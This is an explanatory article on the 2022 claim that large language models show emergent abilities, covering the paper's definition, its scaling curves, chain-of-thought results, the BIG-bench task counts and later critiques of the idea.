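# The 2022 claim that large language models have emergent abilities

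## What the paper claimed and how it defined emergence

Since 2022, machine learning researchers have used "emergent ability" to mean an ability that small language models lack and large ones have. The usage comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper published that year by Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and 13 co-authors at Google Research, Stanford University, UNC Chapel Hill and DeepMind. The paper argued that on some tasks performance stays at the level of guessing as models grow and then climbs well above it, and that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the trend from the smaller models. For this survey, Wei and his colleagues gathered results that other groups had already published, plotted them against model size and added some analyses, but they trained no new models.

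The claim drew attention partly because it bears on safety. If useful abilities can appear without warning, so can dangerous ones. *Emergent abilities in large language models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives autonomous hacking as an example. The paper also became a standard reference. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, the physicist McKenzie (2025) reports that it had more than 5,500 citations after four years.

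### Language models, scale and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training gradually changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the correct next token gets a higher probability. People can then give the model many tasks as text to continue. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a short Stanford HAI article by Wei and Bommasani, gives the example of a prompt that ends with "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", which the translation would naturally complete. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question, such as two film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" before a third, unlabeled review. This does not change the model's parameters.

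The scale of a model is the size of its training, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the amount of text or the amount of computation. Wei and colleagues mostly use computation, in training FLOPs: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training text ran to about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is

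6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ training FLOPs.

Wei and colleagues list the training compute of the largest GPT-3 model as 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Most of their evidence comes from GPT-3 and four other model families. Each family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. Later models have long surpassed all five.

| Model family | Developer and year | Parameters of the largest model | Its training FLOPs |
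|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA, built for dialogue | Google, 2022 | 137 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much computation to train, because DeepMind trained it on far more text. "Larger" can therefore refer to parameters, computation or training data, and "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" warns that no single number captures scale.

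Some effects of scale are easy to forecast. The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. As training compute C grows, the loss L falls approximately as L = a × C⁻ᵇ, a scaling law whose constants a and b researchers fit to small models. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

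The loss, however, is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not directly give a model's score on a particular exam or on three-digit addition. A model that guesses scores about 25 percent on a four-option test and about zero on a task with open-ended answers. Wei and colleagues' claim concerns models whose scores stay close to those levels even while their loss keeps falling.

### From "More Is Different" to the definition

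The idea is much older than language models. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that a scientist who knows the laws governing single particles cannot work out from them how large collections of particles will behave, and that new properties appear at each level of complexity. McKenzie gives two examples: a single gold atom is not shiny, and a small number of niobium atoms do not superconduct.

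Jacob Steinhardt brought the slogan into machine learning research, his own field. His *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) used emergence to mean a qualitative change in behaviour that results from varying a quantity. He treated phase transitions, in which the change happens quickly at some threshold (as when ice melts), as often accompanying emergence but not as part of its meaning. He kept this distinction in a 2022 essay, from which Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition. Also in 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, described how overall performance improves predictably with scale, while performance on a specific task can change abruptly and without warning. The emergence paper would build on this contrast.

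For language models Wei and colleagues then narrowed the idea to one sentence. An ability is emergent, in their words, if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Elsewhere in the paper they add a consequence, that "simply extrapolating" from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. The claim therefore has three parts:

- **absence** below some scale, which in practice means near-random performance;
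- **presence** above it, which means performance well above random;
- **failure of extrapolation** from the models below to the models above.

The paper's one-sentence definition of emergence does not require a sudden jump. Suppose that six models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 25, 25, 25, 31, 38 and 46 percent on a four-option test. The ability is absent in the small models and present in the large ones, so it is emergent even though the scores rise gradually. A line through the first three scores would wrongly predict 25 percent for the rest. A family that scored 25 percent five times and then 70 would also qualify. The difference matters in practice, because a forecaster who missed the start of the gradual climb could still have predicted the sixth score from the fourth and fifth, but could not have predicted the jump to 70 that way.

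The way the paper describes the curves suggests the sudden case. Wei and colleagues write of a "critical threshold" of scale and call the change a phase transition, a term that Steinhardt had kept separate from emergence. Two of the authors, Wei and Tay (2022), went further that November in a Google blog post, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, which calls a task emergent when it "unpredictably surges" from random performance at a specific threshold. In the paper's public discussion on OpenReview, a peer-review site, the authors also gave abilities that "arise smoothly" with scale as examples of non-emergent abilities. Many readers reasonably took suddenness to be part of the definition.

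In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responded to the objection that accuracy would rise smoothly if researchers trained models at every size in between, since one extra parameter will not take a model from 50 to 90 percent. Wei accepted this as reasonable in theory but replied that the curve would still be flat up to some point and then rise, and that the flat part would give no warning of the rise. According to the post, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with a thousandth of its compute or less, but other behaviours could not be predicted even from models with half the compute. This defence shifts the emphasis from the shape of the curve to the failure to predict larger models' abilities from smaller ones, which matters more to anyone who wants to know what the next model will do.

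Wei also conceded in the post that almost every ability meets the definition, because a model with one or two parameters can do nothing. He agreed that this makes the definition true "in an uninteresting way" for tiny models, and passed on the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that it should specify a particular size, which the published version does not. The definition also has to be restricted to a single model family, because a smaller model from one family can have an ability that a larger model from another lacks. Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, with more parameters and more training compute, do not. They suggest that differences in training data and architecture may explain this, and say that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability.

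The paper also uses a different idea of emergence, that models acquire abilities nobody explicitly trained them to have. Bommasani and colleagues had defined emergence in 2021 as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", a definition Steinhardt thought was better suited to self-organising systems. Wei and colleagues use the same idea when they call few-shot tasks unpredictable because pre-training does not explicitly include them. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers.

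Whether anyone trained a model for an ability has no necessary connection with scale. A model family could translate Swahili at every size without anyone having set out to teach it. Conversely, the paper's list of emergent abilities includes 8-digit addition with a "scratchpad", for which researchers deliberately trained models to write out the intermediate steps. The technique helped only above a certain size. The 2022 claim requires that smaller models lack the ability, and evidence that nobody trained a model for the task doesn't show this.

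### From the preprint to the journal

Wei and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in June 2022 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year. They kept the definition of emergence but weakened the claim about what further scaling would do. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that emergence "implies that additional scaling could further expand the range of capabilities", and in the discussion that further scaling "will likely" give larger models new emergent abilities. In the published version, they wrote only that emergence "raises the question" of whether more scaling could do so.

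The softer wording is better because past surprises are some evidence that more will come, but they do not imply it. It is also odd to extrapolate confidently from a list of cases where extrapolation failed. The published version also describes ways the pattern could end: hardware may limit scaling before some abilities appear, tasks very unlike the training data may never become possible, and an ability may appear but level off before it becomes useful.

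Some of the authors' other texts are less cautious. Google's publication page lists the same paper with the authors in a different order and gives it another abstract (Zoph, Raffel and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent abilities of large language models*). This abstract says that emergence "suggests" more scaling could extend the range of tasks, and it includes near-random performance in its description of emergent abilities from the start. In the later blog post, Wei returned to a position close to the preprint's, writing that further scaling "can be expected to elicit more emergent abilities". The prediction attributed to the paper therefore depends a good deal on which text is quoted.

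### Objections to the word "emergence"

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks that language models' abilities are emergent, but for reasons that Wei and colleagues' definition leaves out. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he calls the definition "too phenomenological" because it describes the shape of a graph, not what happens inside the network. He imagines a world in which developers had only ever built very large models. Nobody there could observe that an ability was missing at small scale, so nobody could call it emergent by the 2022 definition, even though it would be the same ability with the same causes. For Havlík, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons, whether it improves suddenly or smoothly.

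Havlík's use of "emergent" is coherent, but it covers practically everything a trained network can do, including abilities that improve steadily and predictably. The word then no longer separates predictable abilities from unpredictable ones, which was the reason for introducing it.

Drawing on complexity science, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system shows emergence when a small set of higher-level variables is enough to describe and predict it without the underlying details. Their main example is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as mass and pressure without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense carries "no requirement for discontinuity", and a discontinuity is not enough to establish it. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody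 writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but that would not count as emergence. By this standard, the 2022 definition is too weak, because a model can satisfy it without any new internal organisation.

Krakauer and colleagues are also cautious about language models because the models learn from vast amounts of structured human knowledge. They call any emergence in such models "knowledge-in", in contrast to the "knowledge-out" emergence of physics, where complex behaviour arises from simple parts that follow simple rules. A language model's new skill may just reflect what was in its training text, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and that seemed to form an internal map of the board. They regard it as a possible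 but unproven example of real emergence, since later work suggested that the map might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb. It falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition because scale played no part in it.

Part of this criticism has a good answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that people use "emergence" loosely and in many ways, and they offer their sentence as a "focused definition" for one purpose. It also doesn't violate an agreed scientific meaning, since McKenzie finds no consensus on what emergence is. He takes its defining mark to be novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. In his framework, discontinuity and novelty can each occur without the other. Water's density jumps when it boils, although liquid and gas do not differ in kind, and some materials acquire new properties through a gradual crossover. McKenzie is willing to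 call an ability novel if large language models have it and small ones do not. This gives the paper's usage some standing in physics, though it compares large wholes with small ones rather than a whole with its parts.

A regularity in scaling curves could also be real and useful even if no one can explain the mechanism behind it. Havlík himself notes that physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics, in terms of pressure, temperature and volume, before anyone could explain them by the motion of molecules.

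The defence does not cover the term "phase transition". In physics, a phase transition involves a reorganisation of the system, usually as a single quantity such as temperature changes. Scale in a language model combines parameters, text and computation, and Krakauer and colleagues are right that a jump in accuracy, even a real one, does not show that anything inside the network has reorganised. Wei and colleagues offered no evidence that it had, and wrote that there were "currently few compelling explanations" for the pattern. The term is separate from their claim about forecasting, which depends on whether the flat stretches and later rises are in the data, and on whether some other measurement of the small models would have made the rises predictable.

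## Scaling curves for few-shot tasks and chain-of-thought prompting

The 2022 paper's twelve main plots show the flat stretches and later rises most clearly. Eight show few-shot scores on a task or benchmark against training FLOPs, with one point per model. The other four concern methods of prompting or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a more specific set of examples).

### Eight few-shot curves

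The first plot covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter model, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, scores well above that. LaMDA models stay near zero until they reach 68 billion parameters, or about 10²³ FLOPs. The threshold is higher for longer numbers, and Wei and colleagues put it at the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 for four- and five-digit addition and subtraction. Some of the steepness may come from exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

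Three more plots use tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language model tests. The three tasks are transliterating words from phonetic symbols, unscrambling letters and answering questions in Persian. Models needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters to do the Persian task. In a fifth task, models learned from examples how words such as compass directions map onto a grid drawn in text, and only the largest GPT-3 beat chance.

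The broadest evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average, while the largest model in each family, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did much better. From the second-largest to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

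On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the GPT-3 models never beat chance. Gopher models beat it only at 280 billion parameters (5 × 10²³ FLOPs), where the score jumps to more than 20 percent above chance. The flat GPT-3 curve is weak evidence, because the test's questions were chosen to make GPT-3 fail.

The task with the highest threshold is Word in Context, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beats guessing at any size. GPT-3's developers had suspected that the problem was its architecture, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a similarly large model that uses context in both directions. PaLM also works from left to right, yet its 540-billion-parameter version (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs) scored above chance. PaLM's training data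 alone cannot explain this, since the 62-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data with about as much compute as GPT-3, did not beat chance. A flat curve is therefore poor evidence that a type of model can never do a task.

### Methods that help only large models

Wei and colleagues use a separate criterion for methods. They call a technique emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They compare the same model with and without the technique, so the test is whether a gap opens between two curves, and neither curve has to start at the level of guessing.

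Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei had introduced earlier in 2022 with a different group of co-authors. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put solved problems in the prompt, usually eight, and wrote out the reasoning for each before its answer.

One test problem concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved examples in the prompt gave only final answers, the model answered 27. When the examples also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained and that 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. The researchers changed only the prompt and did no further training.

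They then compared the two kinds of prompt on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that the LaMDA and PaLM models solved.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.9 | 4.1 |
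| PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowers the scores of both 8-billion-parameter models and raises all the others, so the emergence paper puts the threshold for benefiting from it at about 10²³ FLOPs. PaLM 540B scored 57 percent, beating the previous record of 55 percent, which a GPT-3 model had set after fine-tuning on math word problems and with a second model checking its answers.

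Two variations suggest that chain-of-thought prompting helps because the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Wei, Wang and colleagues had LaMDA 137B write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and it solved 6.4 percent of the problems. When it gave its reasoning only after the answer, it solved 6.1 percent. Both results are close to the 6.5 percent it solved with ordinary prompting.

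Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps. The researchers read 45 mistakes by PaLM 62B and found that 20 came from misunderstanding the problem and 18 from leaving out a step. PaLM 540B corrected many of both kinds. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6, while PaLM 540B first converted feet to inches.

The scale at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help varies by task, even within one model family. The rule that small models do not benefit holds well on GSM8K but less well on other tasks. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, the technique raised the score of PaLM 8B, which was trained with well under 10²³ FLOPs, from 55 to 75 percent. On a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it lowered the score of the largest LaMDA model from 25.5 to 20.6 percent.

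Thresholds for the other three methods differ even more. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow new ones. It hurt the performance of LaMDA models of up to 8 billion parameters and helped only at about 10²³ FLOPs. Scratchpad training for eight-digit addition needed about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and a model of 40 million parameters. The third method concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. This beat standard methods only in the largest model they tested, which had 52 billion parameters and was trained with 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost 3,000 times the compute that the scratchpad needed.

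### Gaps between model sizes

A scaling curve can only narrow a threshold to the range between two trained models, and in 2022 those models were often far apart in scale. Readers can calculate the gaps from the paper's list of models.

| Task and model family | Last size near chance | First size above it | Increase in training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-3 | 6.7B | 13B | 2-fold |
| Arithmetic, LaMDA | 29B | 68B | 5-fold |
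| Word in Context, PaLM | 62B | 540B | 9-fold |
| MMLU, GPT-3 | 13B | 175B | 14-fold |
| MMLU and TruthfulQA, Gopher | 7B | 280B | 43-fold |
| MMLU, Chinchilla | 7B | 70B | 66-fold |

The data for Chinchilla on MMLU fit a sudden leap at 50 billion parameters and a steady climb from 10 billion equally well. The published thresholds reflect this uncertainty. Wei and Tay say in their blog post that models rise above chance on MMLU "above" 10²² FLOPs, which is near the bottom of the gap in the data, whereas the paper lists 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which is at the top.

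The GPT-3 arithmetic result is much better evidence of a sharp rise, because the rise occurs within a doubling of compute. Wei later replotted the data with scale on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

Even so, the small models may give some warning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, gives scores for three-digit addition on its own of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts about a third for the largest model. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points predicts more than 99 percent. A forecaster could have seen that scores were improving but had little basis for predicting how far they would rise.

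Wei's 2023 reply, that a later rise cannot be predicted from flat points, applies to these gaps too. He also noted that, in practice, developers do not train models at closely spaced sizes. PaLM's sizes, for instance, increase about eightfold each time.

The reply is correct about what people could have forecast from the models they had, but developers could have trained others. Chinchilla's largest model saw about 19 tokens of text per parameter. Training a 20-billion-parameter model at the same ratio would have taken about 8 percent as much compute. The rise at 70 billion would have been much less surprising if this smaller model had scored 35 percent on MMLU, but the case for an unpredictable jump would have been stronger if it had scored at chance.

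Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This counts against a single size threshold for all models, but it doesn't rule out jumps within a model family. If ten families each jumped at a different size, their average score would still rise gradually.

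### How the thresholds moved

The idea that abilities emerge at a fixed scale was already in doubt in 2022, because the smaller PaLM 62B had outperformed the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models on 14 BIG-bench tasks. These included solving logic grid puzzles, spotting anachronisms and guessing films from emoji.

Better training could also lower a threshold soon after its discovery, and Wei and colleagues give two examples. Instruction tuning had seemed to require a model of 68 billion parameters, but Sanh and colleagues then obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI combined fine-tuning with human feedback to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones.

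Step-by-step reasoning has since improved much further. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) includes results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its far larger R1. The small model solves 79.0 percent of GSM8K, compared with 56.9 percent for PaLM 540B, which has 360 times as many parameters. It also solves 80.6 percent of MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, and 23.3 percent of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. A version that the paper trains further scores 83.7, 84.8 and 33.3 percent on the same three tests.

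*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) tests more directly whether writing out steps helps a small model, which high scores alone do not show. When prompted to write shorter or longer solutions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 at an intermediate length. More reasoning therefore helped up to a point, in a model slightly smaller than the LaMDA and PaLM models that had gained nothing on GSM8K.

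Models with more parameters also do not always score higher. In *DiffCoT* (2026), Llama3-8B and Ministral3-8B solved none of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. Qwen3-4B, with half as many parameters, used chain-of-thought prompting to solve 5.5 percent of the 2025 problems under the strictest scoring and 23.3 percent under the most lenient.

These results refute any general claim that step-by-step reasoning needs about 100 billion parameters, but they do not show that the 2022 measurements were wrong, because the models differed in training. Wei, Wang and colleagues prompted models that had no special training in reasoning, whereas DeepSeek trained its small model on worked solutions.

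Comparing models by parameter count also exaggerates the change, because developers now train small models on much more text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly more than LaMDA 68B used.

### Are emergent abilities just learning from examples?

Lu and colleagues (2024) questioned what the few-shot curves measure. They argued that many apparently separate emergent abilities are really in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, illustrate in-context learning with altered sums. If the prompt contains "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", a model completes "8 + 3 =" with 12, because in both examples the answer is one more than the true sum.

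To separate this skill from the abilities themselves, Lu and colleagues tested models with and without examples, and with and without instruction tuning. They ran about 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. According to Berti and colleagues, models given no examples scored only slightly above guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, a quiz about Hinduism, mainly tests memory. The second tests grammar with made-up words, and Wei and colleagues had already classed it as a task on which performance improves smoothly.

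Instruction-tuned models complicate the argument because they can do many of these tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues argue that the tuning lets a model use an instruction much as it would use examples. Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the study, says in the blog post *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that in-context learning, memory and proficiency with language together account for what the models can and cannot do, with no need for emergent reasoning.

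A follow-up paper, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), supports part of this. It reports on 90 instruction-tuned models built on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the scores the original models got when prompted with examples. This fits the idea that tuning makes existing abilities easier to use. It is weaker evidence that both kinds of model solve tasks in the same way, since the scores may correlate because some tasks are harder for any model.

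A more basic problem with the argument, as an objection to the 2022 claim, is that Wei and colleagues' eight curves measure few-shot performance, so the examples were part of the ability from the start. Their paper reports that small models fail even with examples and that large ones succeed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues themselves say that a model must be "sufficiently large" to generalise from examples. In-context learning may explain how a large model does a task, but a forecaster still has to work out when in-context learning will become good enough for three-digit addition or MMLU.

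The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), drew much broader conclusions. It calls language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and says that larger ones are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". The prediction about reasoning has failed. Berti and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions and surpassed human experts. Developers gave o3 and similar models extensive extra training in reasoning, so these models' success does not overturn Lu and colleagues' measurements of older models, but it shows that those measurements revealed little about what later models could do.

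## Counts of emergent tasks: BIG-bench and the list of 137

The 2022 paper plotted eight few-shot tasks because their curves were flat and then rose. Tasks chosen this way cannot show how common that shape is, so researchers turned to BIG-bench, to which contributors had submitted a wide range of tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks. Performance on most of them improved smoothly as models grew, but on others it stayed near zero for a while and then jumped, which the BIG-bench team called "breakthrough" behaviour.

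### How BIG-bench scored breakthroughs

The BIG-bench authors also gave breakthroughs a formula, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reproduce under the name "emergence score". It takes one model family's results on a task, ordered from the smallest model to the largest:

score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

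A step is the change from one model to the next. The sign is positive if the model with the highest result is larger than the model with the lowest, and negative otherwise.

Suppose that five models score 2, 1, 3, 2 and 42 percent. The range is 41, and the steps are −1, 2, −1 and 40. The squared steps are 1, 4, 1 and 1,600. Their median is 2.5, whose square root is about 1.6, so the emergence score is about 26. If the five models instead score 2, 12, 22, 32 and 42 percent, every step is 10 and the emergence score is 40 / 10 = 4. The first family scores much higher because its one enormous step hardly affects the median. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also defines a "linearity" score, which uses the mean of the squared steps instead. The steady family still gets 4 on that score, but the family with the jump gets only 2.

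The formula uses model sizes only to put the models in order and ignores how far apart the sizes are. If a developer trains four small models of nearly equal size and then one a hundred times larger, a steady trend will look like a breakthrough. The score is also very sensitive to noise in the small models' results. If the first four results in the jumping family were 2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2, the score would be about 250 instead of 26, although the jump itself would be almost unchanged.

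A high score does not show that small models lack an ability, either. Results of 40, 39, 41, 40 and 80 percent also score 26. Results of 25, 25, 25, 31, 38 and 46 percent meet the 2022 definition of emergence but score only 3.5, less than the 5 that six models would get if their results rose in a straight line. Breakthrough tasks and emergent abilities are therefore different, though they often coincide.

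Some evidence suggests that gaps between model sizes don't fully explain the contrast between breakthrough and linear tasks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 6 breakthrough tasks with 12 linear ones, plotting accuracy against perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, while accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually. However, the researchers chose the tasks because they showed these patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how common either pattern is.

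### Classifying 210 tasks by hand

For Wei and colleagues' paper, two of the co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye from their results, without using the formula. The appendix prints the full lists, which add up as follows.

| Label | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | general knowledge, unit conversion |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | detecting irony, unscrambling words |
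| Emergent only with PaLM | 42 | spotting anachronisms, English proverbs |
| Flat: no model beats chance | 45 | sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | spelling bee, movie recommendation |

By these labels, 67 tasks (32 percent) were emergent and only 28 percent improved smoothly, which fits poorly with the view in the BIG-bench paper that most tasks improve smoothly. The "other" group is also large, and includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but did no better as they grew, and 5 on which they got worse.

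The labels depend on what counts as "near-random", which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. As a safeguard, they called a task emergent only if both labellers agreed with confidence. Since the two worked together, nobody knows how often independent judges would have agreed, but readers can check each case in the published lists.

The researchers then asked what kinds of task tend to be emergent, using the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks. The proportion of emergent tasks was highest for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out, and the researchers found no clear trend overall. A firm trend was unlikely because most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks and some only five, so relabelling a single task could change a proportion by 20 percentage points.

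They were surprised that arithmetic and mathematics had relatively few emergent tasks, since some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. The low count is partly due to how the tasks were classified and counted. Five of the 58 smooth tasks are variants of one task called "simple arithmetic". The main arithmetic task is listed under "other" because, according to a note, the ability emerged at 1 billion parameters, which did not fit any of the categories.

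### The list of 137

In November 2022 Jason Wei extended the count beyond BIG-bench. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a blog post, asks whether emergence is rare and answers with a list:

- **67 BIG-bench tasks**, the same ones that the paper had labelled emergent;
- **51 of the 57 MMLU subjects**, of which 7 emerged with the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla and 44 with the 70-billion-parameter one;
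- **7 other tasks** from four papers, including three-digit addition and subtraction, TruthfulQA and Word in Context;
- **12 prompting strategies**, including chain-of-thought prompting, although a few of the 12 involve further training.

The total depends heavily on what counts as one ability. MMLU's average score is one entry in the 2022 paper's main table, but the exam accounts for 51 of the 137 entries here. Three of the BIG-bench tasks concern proverbs and three concern metaphors. At least five of the strategies get a model to reason in steps or combine several such attempts. A stricter list would be much shorter, and dividing the same exams more finely could make the list longer.

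The list also cannot give an overall rate of emergence, because it leaves out the tasks and strategies that did not qualify. The rate is 32 percent for BIG-bench and 89 percent for MMLU, whose total numbers of tasks are known. Wei took the other 19 entries from papers that had reported an effect, and nobody knows how many other tasks and strategies researchers tried.

Wei concluded that further scaling would lead to more emergent abilities, an idea he found "super exciting". He also recommended work on model architecture, data and prompting. The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, a news report on the list, also treated emergent abilities as a good reason to keep scaling, though past cases do not guarantee new ones.

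### Entries that do not fit

Three BIG-bench tasks on the list "emerge" with PaLM 8B: debugging code, judging whether a question gives enough information, and reading comprehension in Persian. PaLM 8B is the smallest PaLM, so no smaller model in the family could be shown to lack the ability. The comparison is with GPT-3 and LaMDA, as it is for the 14 tasks on which PaLM 62B beat larger models. Training PaLM 8B took about an eighth of the computation used to train the largest GPT-3, so greater scale can't explain its success.

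The 44 MMLU subjects credited to the larger Chinchilla make up nearly a third of the 137 tasks on the list. All 44 are based on a comparison of the same two model sizes, 7 and 70 billion parameters, with no model in between.

Researchers also disagree about individual tasks. The hand labels class the BIG-bench task "periodic elements" as smoothly increasing, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues plot it as a published example of an emergent ability. TruthfulQA is on the list of 137 because Gopher's performance jumped at 280 billion parameters, but the hand labels class performance on BIG-bench's version as unrelated to scale. The labels also cover two versions of a social-bias test, with performance improving smoothly with scale on one and getting worse on the other. In these cases, emergence depends on the combination of task, test format and model family, so "137 abilities" is a misleading description.

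### Could the emergent tasks be flukes?

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the metrics, two of which account for more than 92 percent of the BIG-bench abilities on the list. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons, which is that anyone who examines enough noisy curves will find some that look emergent by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and they count about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which they say makes about a million combinations. The product is 88,000. Even so, if noise produced a convincing breakthrough in one of every thousand curves, there would be 88 false breakthroughs.

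Small tests make such accidents more likely. The "logical arguments" task on the list has only 32 questions, and Wei and colleagues warn that its results may be noisy. On a test with 32 four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer has about a 4 percent chance of getting 13 or more right, a score of about 41 percent or higher.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of the list, though. The labellers gave each task a single label, based mainly on three model families, so they were choosing among roughly 630 curves rather than 88,000. For all 67 emergent labels to be flukes, about one curve in nine would have had to stay near chance and then finish well above it by accident. The objection is a reason to distrust a few hand labels based on very small tests, but it is more serious for anyone who runs the BIG-bench formula over every available metric and keeps the highest scores.

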